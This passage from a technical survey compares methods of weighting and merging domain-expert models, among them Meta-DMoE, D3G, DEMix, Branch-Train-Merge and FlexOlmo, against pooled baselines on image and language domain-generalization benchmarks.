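The sources for tagging included Twitter, which Guo and colleagues added because it was very different from everything else. Leaving Twitter out raised the pooled model to 89.83%, so most of the 1.5-point gain came from handling one bad source. In a version that also used unlabelled target text, the module gave Twitter only 5% to 6% of the weight on average. Tripling the Twitter data lowered the pooled model's mean accuracy from 89.1% to 88.3% and raised the weighted experts' from 90.1% to 91.3%. But Guo and colleagues chose the tagging settings using labelled validation data from the target domain, which leave-one-domain-out testing prohibits.

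On reviews, much of the gain depended on an extra penalty that discourages spreading the weights across many domains, so hiding domains was apparently not enough by itself. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy by an average of 0.95 points on the first version and 0.50 on the second, leaving gains of only 0.2 and 0.3 points over the pooled model.

The comparison also omits the same experts with equal weights, which matters because the hidden-domain loss trains the experts as well as the weights. When books are hidden, the DVD classifier gets a gradient from book reviews, so it becomes better at books. Wright and Augenstein's later experiments with group training suggest that the gain can come from better experts rather than learned weights, since plain averaging of their group-trained models beat learned attention on both tasks. However, Guo and colleagues report that an ordinary gate, which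 sees only the input, did not give promising results.

### From experts to a student

In *Meta-DMoE* (2022), Zhong, Chi and colleagues kept the experts fixed while training the module, so the hidden domain could not improve them. Because they also wanted only one network at test time, their method uses the experts to adapt a *student* to each new domain. The student is an ordinary classifier with a feature extractor and a final layer.

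The experts train first, each on its own source data. Some WILDS domains are too small or lack whole classes, so Zhong and colleagues grouped similar domains and trained one expert per group, ten for the camera-trap dataset iWildCam. Each later training step draws an unlabeled *support set* and a labeled *query set* of images from one source domain.

Every expert turns the support images into feature vectors. The method *masks* the expert for the chosen domain by multiplying its features by zero, so the remaining experts have to manage without it. An *aggregator* then reads all the vectors and outputs one vector per image. The aggregator is a small transformer, a network whose attention layers compare the experts' vectors with one another. The student takes one gradient step that moves its own features closer to the aggregator's output:

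θ′ = θ − a∇‖A(M(x)) − f(x; θ)‖,

where M(x) is the set of expert features after masking, A is the aggregator, f(x; θ) is the student's feature vector and a is the step size. This is *distillation*, which means training one network to reproduce another's output. The student's final layer does not change in this step.

Next, the adapted student classifies the labelled query images. The method backpropagates the classification loss through the gradient step to update the aggregator and the student's starting parameters. The aggregator therefore learns to produce features that make the student more accurate after one step of imitation, even if those features would work poorly for classification on their own.

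On a new domain, all the experts process a small batch of unlabelled images, 24 for iWildCam and 64 to 75 for the other *WILDS* datasets. The student takes one update step and then classifies the rest of the domain alone. No expert is masked at this stage, so the aggregator's input lacks the row of zeros it had during training. This is a small change with ten experts, but it affects a third of the input with three.

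Zhong and colleagues compared five aggregators on iWildCam. *Macro F1* is the F1 score averaged over animal species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| How the experts' features become one vector | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value of each feature | 69.2 | 29.2 |
| Average | 69.7 | 25.0 |
| Learned weighted sum | 70.7 | 32.8 |
| Learned projection by a small network | 73.7 | 32.7 |
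| Transformer | 77.2 | 34.0 |
| No experts (pooled model) | 71.6 | 31.0 |

The transformer clearly did best, but the method closest to a weighting module is the learned weighted sum, which was only 1.0 point more accurate than the average and slightly less accurate than the pooled model. A transformer can output features that are not a weighted average of the experts' features, so most of its advantage comes from something other than weighting the experts.

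Training the aggregator on simulated shifts helped. Zhong and colleagues got 77.2% accuracy when they trained both the aggregator and the student on simulated shifts, compared with 74.8% when they pretrained the aggregator as part of an ordinary classifier and trained only the student on the shifts. The evidence for masking is mixed. It raised iWildCam accuracy from 74.1% to 77.2% but lowered macro F1 from 35.1 to 34.0. On satellite images, it raised average accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered accuracy in the worst region by 1.4.

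It is also unclear how much the experts add beyond what the unlabelled test images provide. On tumour slides from a new hospital, Meta-DMoE scored 91.4% and the pooled model 70.3%. But a method that adapts a single network to batches of test images scored 87.2%, so most of the gap can be closed without domain experts.

Chen and colleagues later reran Meta-DMoE and the pooled model with ResNet-18 on five datasets. Meta-DMoE averaged 59.0% and the pooled model 58.1%. The gains were 1.2 points on PACS, 0.2 on VLCS, 1.6 on OfficeHome, 1.2 on TerraInc and 0.7 on DomainNet. The DomainNet gain had been 3.3 points in the original tests, which used ResNet-50. In the rerun, MLDG, which simulates domain shifts while training a single model, averaged 58.6%, so it achieved about half of Meta-DMoE's gain without experts. CORAL, which trains a single network to have similar feature statistics in every source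 domain, averaged 59.4%.

### Three domains give three simulated shifts

Hiding domains gives the module the right kind of training example, but very few of them. Each PACS run has thousands of source images but only three domains to hide. The 2,048 paintings are all examples of one case, in which art is the unfamiliar domain, and with 20,000 paintings the module would only learn that same case more precisely.

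Suppose we want to know how accurate a weighting rule is on new domains in general. Its accuracy varies from domain to domain with a standard deviation of 10 points, and on any single image the result is right or wrong, with a standard deviation of about 50 points. With K hidden domains and n images in each, the standard error of the estimate is

√(10²/K + 50²/(Kn)).

For three domains with 2,000 images each, this is 5.81 points. Using ten times as many images per domain reduces it only to 5.78, while spreading the original 6,000 images over 30 domains reduces it to 1.9. The module's effective sample size is therefore close to the number of domains.

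The PACS stand-ins show how misleading three shifts can be. With three source domains, hiding one leaves two experts, so each simulated shift shows only which of the two is better. For example, if sketches are the new domain, art beats photo on the hidden cartoons, cartoon beats photo on the hidden paintings, and art beats cartoon on the hidden photographs. A module that learned just these comparisons would rank art first, but on sketches the cartoon-trained model is actually best. The same exercise for all four new domains gives:

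| New domain | Ranking from the hidden source domains | Actual ranking on the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Art | cartoon, sketch, photo | cartoon, photo, sketch |
| Cartoon | art, photo, sketch | sketch, art, photo |
| Photo | cartoon, sketch, art | art, cartoon, sketch |
| Sketch | art, cartoon, photo | cartoon, art, photo |

The ranking puts the best model first only for art, and puts it last for cartoons and photographs. Always using the top-ranked model would give an average accuracy of 70.0%, better than the 65.0% from choosing a model at random but well below the 74.6% from always choosing the best one. A real module also takes the image as input, so it could do better than a fixed ranking, but it still has to learn how resemblance relates to accuracy from three examples of an unfamiliar domain.

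iWildCam has about 80 times as many domains as PACS, and Zhong and colleagues think the lack of variety in PACS limited their method, which scored 86.9% there, compared with 85.5% for the pooled model. On iWildCam, they also divided a fixed amount of data among different numbers of experts. Accuracy rose from 70.4% with two experts to 74.1% with five and 77.2% with ten. Adding experts provides more combinations to learn from, but it also adds parameters and narrows each expert's specialty, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having more domains.

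### Using information about the domains

One way round the shortage of domains is to tell the module something about them that the images don't show. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*, used *metadata*, such as the location of a country or the interactions between proteins. Their method, D3G, has a shared feature extractor and a separate classification head for each source domain. For a new domain t, it predicts

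Σₖ aₖₜ fₖ(x) / Σₖ aₖₜ,

where aₖₜ measures how closely source domain k is related to domain t. Every image from the new domain gets the same weights.

The relation a blends a fixed part and a learned part. The fixed part comes directly from the metadata, for instance geographical proximity. For the learned part, a small network turns each domain's metadata into a vector, and the vectors are compared. In training, each head learns from its own domain. An additional loss scores predictions for every example made by the other heads alone, weighted by their relations to the example's domain, so D3G hides domains too.

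Geographic distance does not always show which domains are relevant to each other. Turkey is close to Syria and Saudi Arabia, but Yao and colleagues point out that European architecture has influenced Turkey's residential buildings. In satellite image classification, the learned part of the weighting weakened Turkey's relation to both countries.

Their theorem describes when the weighting should work. It places each domain at a point in an r-dimensional unit cube and makes three main assumptions. The points spread uniformly over the cube. The correct heads of two domains differ by at most a constant times the distance between their points, so nearby domains need similar predictions. And every source head has been learned well from its own data. With N source domains, at least n examples in each, and weights that depend on distance relative to a bandwidth B, the extra loss compared with the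 new domain's correct head is at most of order

B + √(C/(n N Bʳ)),

where C measures the complexity of the heads. A larger B includes more distant domains, which adds error from their different heads. A smaller B leaves fewer heads to average, which adds noise.

More images per domain reduce only the noise. However many there are, B can't be smaller than the distance to the nearest source domain, because then no head would get any weight and, in the theory, a head that outputs zero would be used instead. If r numbers describe each domain and the N source domains are placed at random, that distance shrinks roughly as N^(−1/r). Going from 3 domains to 300 makes it ten times smaller when r is 2, but only about a third smaller when r is 10. So metadata helps most when a few known quantities capture what changes between domains.

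Yao and colleagues also prove that, if the relations are accurate, weighting by them gives a lower worst-case loss than equal weights. For example, suppose each domain's correct output equals its position on a line. With sources at 0.1 and 0.9 and a new domain at 0.2, equal weights predict 0.5, an error of 0.3, while using only the nearer source gives an error of 0.1. The proof compares D3G with averaging, so it doesn't establish that D3G beats a pooled model.

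In the experiments, D3G beat it on all six tests. When models trained on 24 northern US states were used to predict temperatures in 24 southern ones, the mean squared error fell from 0.445 to 0.342. Two of the tests also show where the gain came from. One is land-use classification in Asia, scored by accuracy in the worst region. The other is predicting whether a molecule binds to an unfamiliar protein, scored by *AUC*, the percentage of pairs of one binding and one non-binding example that the model ranks in the right order.

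| Model | Land use in Asia | Protein binding |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 26.05 | 74.11 |
| Pooled model, fine-tuned on data reweighted by relation | 27.03 | 76.31 |
| D3G heads, equal weights | 26.93 | 76.17 |
| D3G heads, fixed relations | 27.43 | 77.66 |
| D3G heads, learned relations only | 21.18 | 77.09 |
| D3G heads, both | 28.12 | 78.67 |

Even with equal weights, the heads beat the pooled model by a little under half of the full gain in both columns, and the relations account for the rest. The pooled model also received the metadata as input, and fine-tuning it on data from related domains recovered about half the gain, so some of the benefit comes from the extra information rather than from having experts. The land use result is less certain because the pooled model's score varied by 3.84 points across runs.

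Relying on learned relations alone worked on the proteins but did very badly on the Asian images, which come from only 18 countries. The fixed relations apparently keep the network from learning something spurious when there are so few domains. D3G also can't help if the metadata shows no source domain close to the test domain. In a test with artificial domains, it failed on those without a nearby source domain. PACS has no obvious metadata apart from the names of its styles.

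### Fitting the weights on the new domain

*GLUE* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled images from the new domain to choose the coefficients for averaging experts' parameters. It shifts the coefficients slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite one, measures the loss of both merged networks on those images, and moves the coefficients towards the version with the lower loss. Each step takes two forward passes and no backpropagation. After fitting the coefficients, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the whole merged network on data from the new domain.

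The weights now only have to generalize to more images from the same domain. With ten experts, GLUE fits nine independent numbers, and every labelled target image helps to determine them. Even a simpler rule based on measured accuracy would work, because on 400 labelled sketches the standard error of an expert's accuracy is about 2.4 points, small enough to distinguish the cartoon-trained stand-in at 68.1% from the photo-trained one at 56.5%.

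The leave-one-domain-out rules prohibit training the weighting module on labelled images from the test domain. Using such images also changes what counts as a fair comparison, because someone with labelled sketches could fine-tune the pooled model on them. Park and colleagues used 10,000 labelled target images, half as many as the ten experts had in total for training, but they did not compare their method with a pooled model or with a network trained only on those 10,000 images.

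GLUE wasn't tested on a new domain either. Each expert trained on 2,000 pictures from one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, with some classes much more common than others, and the target was the same dataset with its normal class proportions. GLUE's accuracy after fine-tuning was up to 8.5 points higher than with coefficients based on the amount of training data, which were equal here because every expert had the same amount. This is good evidence that equal coefficients can be a bad starting point for merging, but it doesn't show how to choose coefficients for an unfamiliar domain.

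### Better weights or better experts?

Li and colleagues built their method, GuiDG, on their risk bound for mixture targets. It starts from CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. Each expert is a set of 16 learned vectors that replace the ordinary wording of the description, so it can adapt CLIP to a domain such as sketches without changing the image or text encoder. GuiDG trains one expert per source domain and then freezes the experts. It then trains CLIP's image encoder together with an attention module that sets the experts' weights from the image.

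Each image's loss in this second stage is Σₖ wₖ(x) lossₖ(x), so the module lowers it by moving weight to the expert with the smallest loss. For a source image, that will often be the expert for the image's own domain. No domain is held out, so the module is never trained without that expert, although Li and colleagues argue that training on all the source domains exposes it to enough different situations to generalize. The weights are a softmax of cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, so with three experts, none can get more than 79% of the weight. This limit may protect the module from saturation.

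Li and colleagues compared GuiDG with a pooled CLIP model whose parameters they had averaged with the original CLIP's. With full training data, GuiDG's average accuracy over PACS, VLCS, TerraIncognita, OfficeHome and DomainNet was about 1.1 points higher. On PACS, GuiDG scored 97.6% and the pooled model 96.7%. Adding GuiDG to CLIPood, a stronger way of fine-tuning a single CLIP model, raised average accuracy by only 0.3 points, with no gain on PACS or DomainNet.

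On ImageNet and its variants, with 16 training images per class, the pooled model scored 66.2%, the experts with equal weights 67.6% and the experts with learned weights 67.9%. The learned weights contributed 0.3 points of the 1.7-point gain over the pooled model. They seemed sensible, since the module gave the lowest weight to the least accurate expert in every case that Li and colleagues plotted, but the experts may have been too similar for the weighting to matter much.

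Specialization may not matter much either. Li and colleagues also split ImageNet's training set at random into four parts and trained an expert on each, which is close to the control missing from the PACS comparison. These experts couldn't specialize in a style, but GuiDG still raised mean accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet from 59.4% to 61.0%, about as large a gain as with real domains. Most of the gain could come from having several sets of learned vectors or from training in two stages.

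MEDRO, from Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025), tries to make the experts less dangerous off-domain. It has a shared feature extractor and one classification head per source domain. With Rᵢⱼ for the loss of head i on domain j, it minimizes

Σᵢ Rᵢᵢ + γ maxᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ.

The first term keeps every head good at its own domain. The second penalizes the pairing of a head and a domain with the highest loss, such as the photo head on cartoons, out of nine pairings when there are three domains. γ sets the strength of this penalty. In practice, training gradually shifts weight towards the pairings with the highest losses instead of using only the worst one. Heads trained this way are no longer pure domain experts, because they also learn from other domains they handle badly.

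At test time, MEDRO averages the heads' raw scores or uses a gate. Jeong and colleagues train the gate afterwards, on validation data with known domain labels. They tested both versions on eight datasets where the groups in the data, such as waterbirds photographed on land, may be rare in training. The score is accuracy on the worst group, averaged over the datasets:

| Model | Worst-group accuracy |
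|---|---|
| Pooled model trained by ERM | 57.6 |
| One classifier, extra weight on groups with high loss (GroupDRO) | 67.4 |
| Several GroupDRO heads, averaged | 67.8 |
| MEDRO heads, averaged | 69.5 |
| MEDRO heads, weighted by the gate | 70.0 |

MEDRO beats the ordinary pooled model by 12.4 points, but 9.8 of them come from giving hard groups more weight, which works with a single classifier. Using several heads adds 0.4, training them on mismatched domains adds 1.7, and the gate adds 0.5. LISA, a single-model method that mixes training examples from different groups, scored 69.3%.

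Most of these tests involve familiar groups in new proportions. Jeong and colleagues also ran three *WILDS* tests with new hospitals, camera locations or countries. On the hospital slides, MEDRO scored 87.8% and a pooled model with the same pretraining scored 84.2%. On iWildCam, their macro F1 scores were 31.5 and 31.0, a difference well within the variation between runs. All three tests gave the heads equal weights, so they don't show whether the gate works on a new domain.

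## Experts that are language models

The weighting modules for images had to learn which experts to weight more heavily before the new domain arrived, because the test images have no labels. Text needs no separate labels, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the actual next token in an existing document shows how good that prediction was. The text so far is therefore evidence about which expert suits the document.

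The combination rules hardly change, except that output averaging happens at every token, and the convexity guarantee holds at each one. The usual score is *perplexity*, the exponential of the mean cross-entropy per token. A perplexity of 20 means the correct token typically gets a probability of 1 in 20, so lower is better.

Averaging token probabilities works only if the experts split text into the same tokens. *Fusing Models with Complementary Expertise* (Wang, Polo and colleagues, 2023) notes that this is rarely true of openly available models, so in practice the experts are fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model. Starting from the same model also makes parameter averaging more likely to work.

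### Updating the weights token by token

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, set the experts' weights with Bayes' theorem. Before token t, the weight of expert j is

wⱼ(t) = πⱼ Pⱼ(x₁…xₜ₋₁) / Σₖ πₖ Pₖ(x₁…xₜ₋₁),

where x₁…xₜ₋₁ are the tokens so far, πⱼ is the expert's prior weight and Pⱼ is the product of the probabilities that the expert gave to those tokens. This is the distribution-weighted rule again, except that nobody has to estimate the densities separately. A language model is already a density estimate for its own domain.

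Take the passage "The patient appealed the verdict" and three experts for medical, legal and review text, with equal prior weights. The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token:

| Word | Medical expert's probability | Legal expert's probability | Review expert's probability | Weights after the word (medical / legal / review) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.30 / 0.40 / 0.30 |
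| patient | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.85 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| appealed | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.27 / 0.72 / 0.01 |
| the | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.22 / 0.77 / 0.01 |
| verdict | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.01 / 0.99 / 0.00 |

Each new set of weights is the old weights multiplied by the three probabilities in the row, then rescaled to add up to 1. After "patient", for example, the products are 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.0060, 0.40 × 0.002 = 0.0008 and 0.30 × 0.001 = 0.0003, so the medical expert's new weight is 0.0060/0.0071 = 0.85. The combination gives "verdict" a probability of 0.039, compared with 0.017 under equal weights. But it gives "appealed" only 0.0003, compared with 0.0007 under equal weights, because "patient" had just moved most of the weight to the medical expert.

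Over a longer text, such mistakes can't add up to much. Multiply the combined probabilities of all T tokens together. Each one equals the group's total probability for the text including that token, divided by its total for the text before it, so everything cancels except

Σⱼ πⱼ Pⱼ(x₁…x_T) ≥ πₖ Pₖ(x₁…x_T) for any expert k.

Taking the negative logarithm shows that the combination's total loss is at most ln(1/πₖ) above expert k's. With eight experts and equal priors, that is ln 8 ≈ 2.1 for the whole text. Over 1,024 tokens, the combination's perplexity is therefore at most 0.2% above expert k's.

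This is a much stronger guarantee than convexity gives, because it compares the combination with the best expert instead of the average one. It also holds on a new domain, since the proof assumes nothing about where the text comes from. The pooled model is not one of the experts, but if it were added to make a group of nine, the combination's total loss over the whole text would exceed the pooled model's by at most ln 9 ≈ 2.2. An image classifier could have the same guarantee only if someone revealed the correct label after every picture.

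The weights do saturate. If one expert's loss is lower than another's by 0.05 per token, the ratio of their weights grows by a factor of about 22,000 over 200 tokens. A domain classifier's weights could saturate because of the background colour, whereas an expert here has to predict the text better to gain weight, which is a better reason to trust it. But a nearly one-sided weighting adjusts slowly when a document changes subject.

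The guarantee applies to text that already exists, and not to text that the group generates. If the next token comes from the combination itself, token x appears with probability p(x) = Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ(x), where pⱼ(x) is expert j's probability for it. Expert k's expected new weight is then

Σₓ p(x) · wₖpₖ(x)/p(x) = wₖ.

On average the weight doesn't move, so the group's own output says nothing about which expert is right. Only the user's question does.

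### Text domains that no expert trained on

Gururangan and colleagues trained models on eight kinds of text, including court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews, and tested them on eight others, including computer code, contracts, tweets and Yelp reviews. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters per GPU, which is tiny by current standards. Each layer of a DEMix model has eight copies of the feed-forward block (the part that processes each token separately), one for each source domain. The attention layers and embeddings are shared and trained on all eight domains, so these experts are less independent than the ones on PACS.

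The table shows mean perplexity on the eight unseen domains:

| Model | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, equal data from each domain | 25.3 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 17.1 |
| Best single expert for each new domain | 28.8 | 23.8 | 21.8 | 21.1 |
| Equal weights | 27.2 | 22.4 | 21.5 | 20.1 |
| Updated weights, equal priors | 24.5 | 20.5 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| Updated weights, priors from earlier test text | 21.9 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 17.1 |
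| Updated weights, priors from a sample of the new domain | 21.4 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 17.0 |

As on PACS, equal weights beat the best single expert, even when Gururangan and colleagues picked that expert by its test score, but lost to the pooled model at every size.

Updating helped a lot. With equal priors, the combination starts afresh on each block of 1,024 tokens and still beats the best single expert by 11% at the largest size. The guarantee was only that it wouldn't be much worse, but it can do better because different passages in one domain suit different experts. Carrying the weights over from earlier blocks helped further, since neighbouring blocks come from the same domain. Entropy-adaptive merging gained in a similar way from batches of images, but it used entropies instead of actual losses.

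The last row uses 100 sequences (102,400 tokens) from the new domain to set the priors, which breaks the leave-one-domain-out rules. Setting the priors from earlier test text needs no separate sample and does nearly as well, so little of the result depends on the sample.

Two things make the result less impressive. The lead over the pooled model shrinks with size, from 3.4 points at 125M parameters to zero at 1.3B. The largest improvement over the ordinary pooled model was on tweets, where Gururangan and colleagues report an average gain of 67%, so tweets may account for much of the average lead, as cartoons did for the deficit on PACS.

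Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, separated the experts completely. They spent half of the computing budget on one *seed* model trained on all eight source domains, copied it eight times and trained each copy on one domain. The test domains were the same as for DEMix. They also ran the control that was missing on PACS, in which the eight copies train on random splits of the data. These are mean perplexities on the unseen domains:

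| Model | 125M | 350M | 750M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 25.2 | 20.8 | 19.3 | 18.4 |
| Random-split models, outputs combined | 26.0 | 23.1 | 20.9 | 20.4 |
| Domain experts, outputs combined with updated weights | 22.4 | 18.6 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Domain experts, equal parameter averaging | 31.0 | 22.4 | 20.8 | 19.5 |

The random-split models did worse than the pooled model, so dividing the training among eight networks hurts performance. The domain experts more than made up for this loss, so specialization helped on unseen text when the experts were weighted well. Unlike DEMix's, their lead over the pooled model persisted at the largest size, where it was 2.1 points. In contrast, GuiDG's image experts gained about as much from random splits as from real domains. Combining the eight experts' outputs uses 10.4 billion parameters at the largest size, compared with 1.3 billion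 for the pooled model, although training took about the same compute for both.

Averaging the experts' parameters equally gave worse results than the pooled model at every size. Averaging them with the domain weights worked much better, and the resulting single network outperformed the pooled model on both familiar and unseen domains at every size except the smallest. Without the seed phase, parameter averaging gave perplexities in the thousands, even though all the experts had started from the same random weights. This fits the earlier finding that networks must share some training before averaging their parameters works.

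All the good results in *Branch-Train-Merge* use a sample of the target domain to set the weights, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation. The new domains also closely resembled some of the source domains. In a larger experiment with 64 experts, the most probable expert for tweets about COVID was the Twitter expert, with a weight of 0.48, and for IMDB film reviews it was the expert on film and TV reviews, with 0.66. In that experiment, even the most probable expert alone did better on unseen domains than a pooled model trained with the same compute. On PACS, by contrast, the best stand-in expert always lost. A new domain is much more likely to have a close match when there are 64 source domains to choose from.

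### Ten adapters and 256 familiar tasks

The most thorough recent comparison is by Lotfi and colleagues, and its results look like the opposite of those on PACS. Their experts are *LoRA adapters* for Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. An adapter keeps a pretrained weight matrix W fixed and adds to it the product AB of two thin matrices, so fine-tuning trains only A and B.

The adapters came from a public library with one for each of 256 tasks in the Flan collection, such as translation, classifying reviews and answering questions about a paragraph. The library's makers had also grouped the tasks into ten clusters by the similarity of their adapters and trained one new adapter per cluster. Lotfi and colleagues mainly used these ten adapters. They measured loss on the test sets of all 256 tasks without labeling each input with its task.

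From best to worst, the main methods ranked as follows:

1. An oracle that always uses the adapter for the right cluster.
2. Learned routing, where the coefficients for averaging the adapters' parameters depend on the input and the layer.
3. Output averaging with learned fixed weights.
4. Output averaging with equal weights.
5. Parameter averaging with learned fixed weights.
6. Parameter averaging with equal weights.
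7. One shared adapter trained on all 256 tasks.

The shared adapter, which is the pooled model, came last, behind every listed method of combining experts, including the two that failed on PACS.

But the experts had already trained on all 256 tasks, and the learned weights came from those tasks' training data, so none of this tests a new domain. Many of the tasks are also closely related. For example, one of the ten clusters contains only differently worded versions of a single reading-comprehension dataset.

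The shared adapter may also be a weak baseline. If it has the same rank as the experts, it is the same size as the merged adapter that beat it, so a better adapter of that size existed and training on all the tasks together did not produce it. Longer training or a higher rank might have changed the bottom of the ranking.

Merging the experts did worse than averaging their outputs, although interpolating between pairs of experts produced no loss barrier on their combined data. The absence of a barrier is a weak result here, because a barrier is measured relative to the experts' mean loss, which on a mixed set of tasks includes each expert's errors on the other's task. For every pair that Lotfi and colleagues plotted, using the right expert for each input still beat the points on the line between the two experts.

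One possible source of trouble turned out to be harmless. Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately gives

(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ AᵢBⱼ,

which pairs each expert's A with every other expert's B, just as averaging whole image classifiers pairs one expert's head with another's encoder. Lotfi and colleagues also averaged the products AᵢBᵢ directly, which removes the mismatched pairs, and the loss was about the same.

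In one experiment, they chose the output weights that minimize Σᵢ λᵢMᵢₜ on the worst task t, where Mᵢₜ is expert i's loss on that task, instead of fitting the weights by gradient descent. This did worse than equal weights, with an average loss of 1.150 against 0.990, partly because they optimized for the worst task but measured the mean. The objective is also only the weighted average of the experts' losses, which ignores the benefit of disagreement, and 70% of the resulting weights were zero.

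Averaging outputs or parameters also worked better with the ten broader adapters than with the 256 narrow ones. This is expected if adapters that perform poorly outside their domains make an average worse, since an adapter for a whole cluster of tasks is outside its domain less often.

Learned routing came close to the oracle and depended little on how many experts it used. Using one expert per input instead of four changed its loss by only 0.013. The same restriction changed the loss by 0.303 for *Arrow*, a routing method that derives its weights from the adapters without training.

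### When only one expert can answer

Wang and colleagues illustrate the risk of equal weights with a question about Pythagoras's theorem and three experts, in geometry, natural science and history. Only the geometry expert can answer the question well, but the other two can outweigh it if they favour the same wrong word. The same can happen with three image classifiers when only one is relevant.

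*Fusion of Experts* trains a small network on labelled data from all the experts' domains. For classification, the network predicts the class from the experts' outputs. For text generation, it uses their internal representations to choose one expert to write the answer.

Wang and colleagues measured the drowning-out effect on images, with 20 experts that had each learned different parts of CIFAR-100. The experts' mean accuracy was 50.0%. Averaging their outputs gave 76.6%, picking the most confident expert 74.1%, the learned network 82.1%, and always using the intended expert 87.6%. So averaging drowned out some correct answers, but it was still far better than a typical expert. Picking the most confident expert again did slightly worse than averaging, even though the experts were trained with a method that usually improves calibration.

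With language models, the learned network picked the right expert for 99.1% of texts, both when classifying sentiment and when writing summaries. In summarization it scored 23.7 on ROUGE-2, which measures how many word pairs a summary shares with a reference summary, while the best single expert scored 12.0. Neither comparison included averaging the experts' outputs with equal weights, so they don't show how badly that would have done. In sentiment classification, one expert got 0% of poems and 0.4% of reviews right. Scores that far below guessing suggest that the models use different codes for "positive" and "negative", which would make averaging their outputs meaningless.

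All of these tests used mixtures of the experts' own domains. Language models seem to identify familiar domains easily, since Wang and colleagues could choose the right sentiment expert almost as well when they used only one expert's internal representation, whether or not that expert suited the text.

### Routing inside the network

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, provide a clearer case of a knowledgeable expert losing its influence. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public web text and trained experts on mathematics, code and educational text, imagining owners who can't share their data. The table gives scores out of 100 on mathematics, on coding and on average over eight groups of benchmarks:

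| Model | Mathematics | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Mathematics expert | 50.4 | 18.1 | 42.5 |
| Code expert | 6.0 | 22.4 | 27.5 |
| Parameter averaging, equal weights | 17.5 | 8.2 | 39.6 |
| Parameter averaging, likelihood weights | 18.5 | 14.8 | 42.2 |
| Output averaging, likelihood weights | 21.2 | 22.3 | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo's routing | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
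| Pooled model, same compute, half the data | 49.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
| Pooled model, all the data, twice the compute | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

The likelihood weights are higher for models that better predict the text of the question, whether or not they can answer it. On code, the combination nearly matched the code expert, but on mathematics it scored 29 points lower than the mathematics expert. This is probably because many mathematics questions are short stories about apples or train tickets, which a model of ordinary web text can predict well but can't solve. A domain classifier had the same problem with the realistic painting of a dog.

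FlexOlmo combines experts within each layer instead of averaging whole networks. Each expert is a set of feed-forward blocks, and in every layer a router chooses and weights experts for each token. The weighted sum of their outputs goes on to the next layer. A token can therefore go to the mathematics expert in one layer and the public model in another.

To make separately trained blocks fit together, each owner trains theirs alongside a frozen copy of the public model's blocks, with the attention layers also frozen. Without this step, the average score fell to 38.8. The router also needs no pooled data. It has one vector per expert, which starts as an average representation of that owner's documents and continues to train with the expert. The average score with this router was 46.7, and tuning the router afterwards on public text that resembles the private data raised it to 47.8.

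FlexOlmo beats the pooled model in the table by 1.5 points when both use the same compute, but loses to it by 3.7 points when both use all the data. The pooled model is also a mixture-of-experts network, and training it on the same data takes about twice as much compute. With seven private datasets, FlexOlmo scored 52.4 and likelihood-weighted output averaging scored 47.6, but that comparison didn't include a pooled model.

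A successor, BAR, applies the idea to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) made experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. They averaged any shared layers that had diverged and trained a router on 5% of the instruction data from all the domains. BAR scored 49.1 on average. A single model trained on the pooled data scored 47.8 without *mid-training*, an intermediate stage of training on large domain datasets, and 50.5 with it.

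The second pooled model is the fairer comparison, because BAR's mathematics and code experts had mid-training too. Nearly all of the pooled model's lead comes from code, where it scored 59.6 and BAR scored 49.9. The two are level on average across the other six categories. BAR's advantage is that one can replace a single expert without retraining the rest. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised BAR's coding score by 16.5 points, and no other category fell by more than half a point.

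Equal parameter averaging did badly here. It scored 36.9 when the experts had skipped mid-training and only 6.5 when they hadn't, a score at which the model barely works. Morrison and colleagues think mid-training moved the experts too far apart, although all of them started from one pretrained model. They didn't test output averaging. *Branch-Train-Merge* had already shown that output averaging performs well when the experts are weighted well, but it needs more compute with every added expert. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason for merging experts into one routed network.

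Routing also adds computation, since BAR's scores come from running all five sets of blocks on every token. With only the router's first choice active, the mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 12.2, though the mathematics expert had scored 55.8 with just the original model's blocks beside it. The router had learned to blend five experts, and its top choice alone is evidently unreliable.

### Which results contradict the image experiments?

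The comparisons with a pooled model look inconsistent until one sorts them by where the test text came from:

| Test data | Combination | Language models: result against pooled model | Images: result against pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, mixed | Equal output weights | Better (Lotfi and colleagues) | Worse on digits and office objects |
| Familiar tasks, mixed | Input-dependent weights | Better (Lotfi and colleagues) | Slightly better on digits and office objects |
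| Mostly familiar skills | Routing inside the network | Better at equal compute, worse with all the data (Shi and colleagues) | No close counterpart |
| New domains | Equal output weights | Worse (Gururangan and colleagues) | Worse on PACS |
| New domains | Equal parameter weights | Worse (Li and colleagues) | Worse on PACS |
| New domains | Weights updated from the text | Better, or tied at the largest DEMix size | No counterpart, because labels don't arrive |

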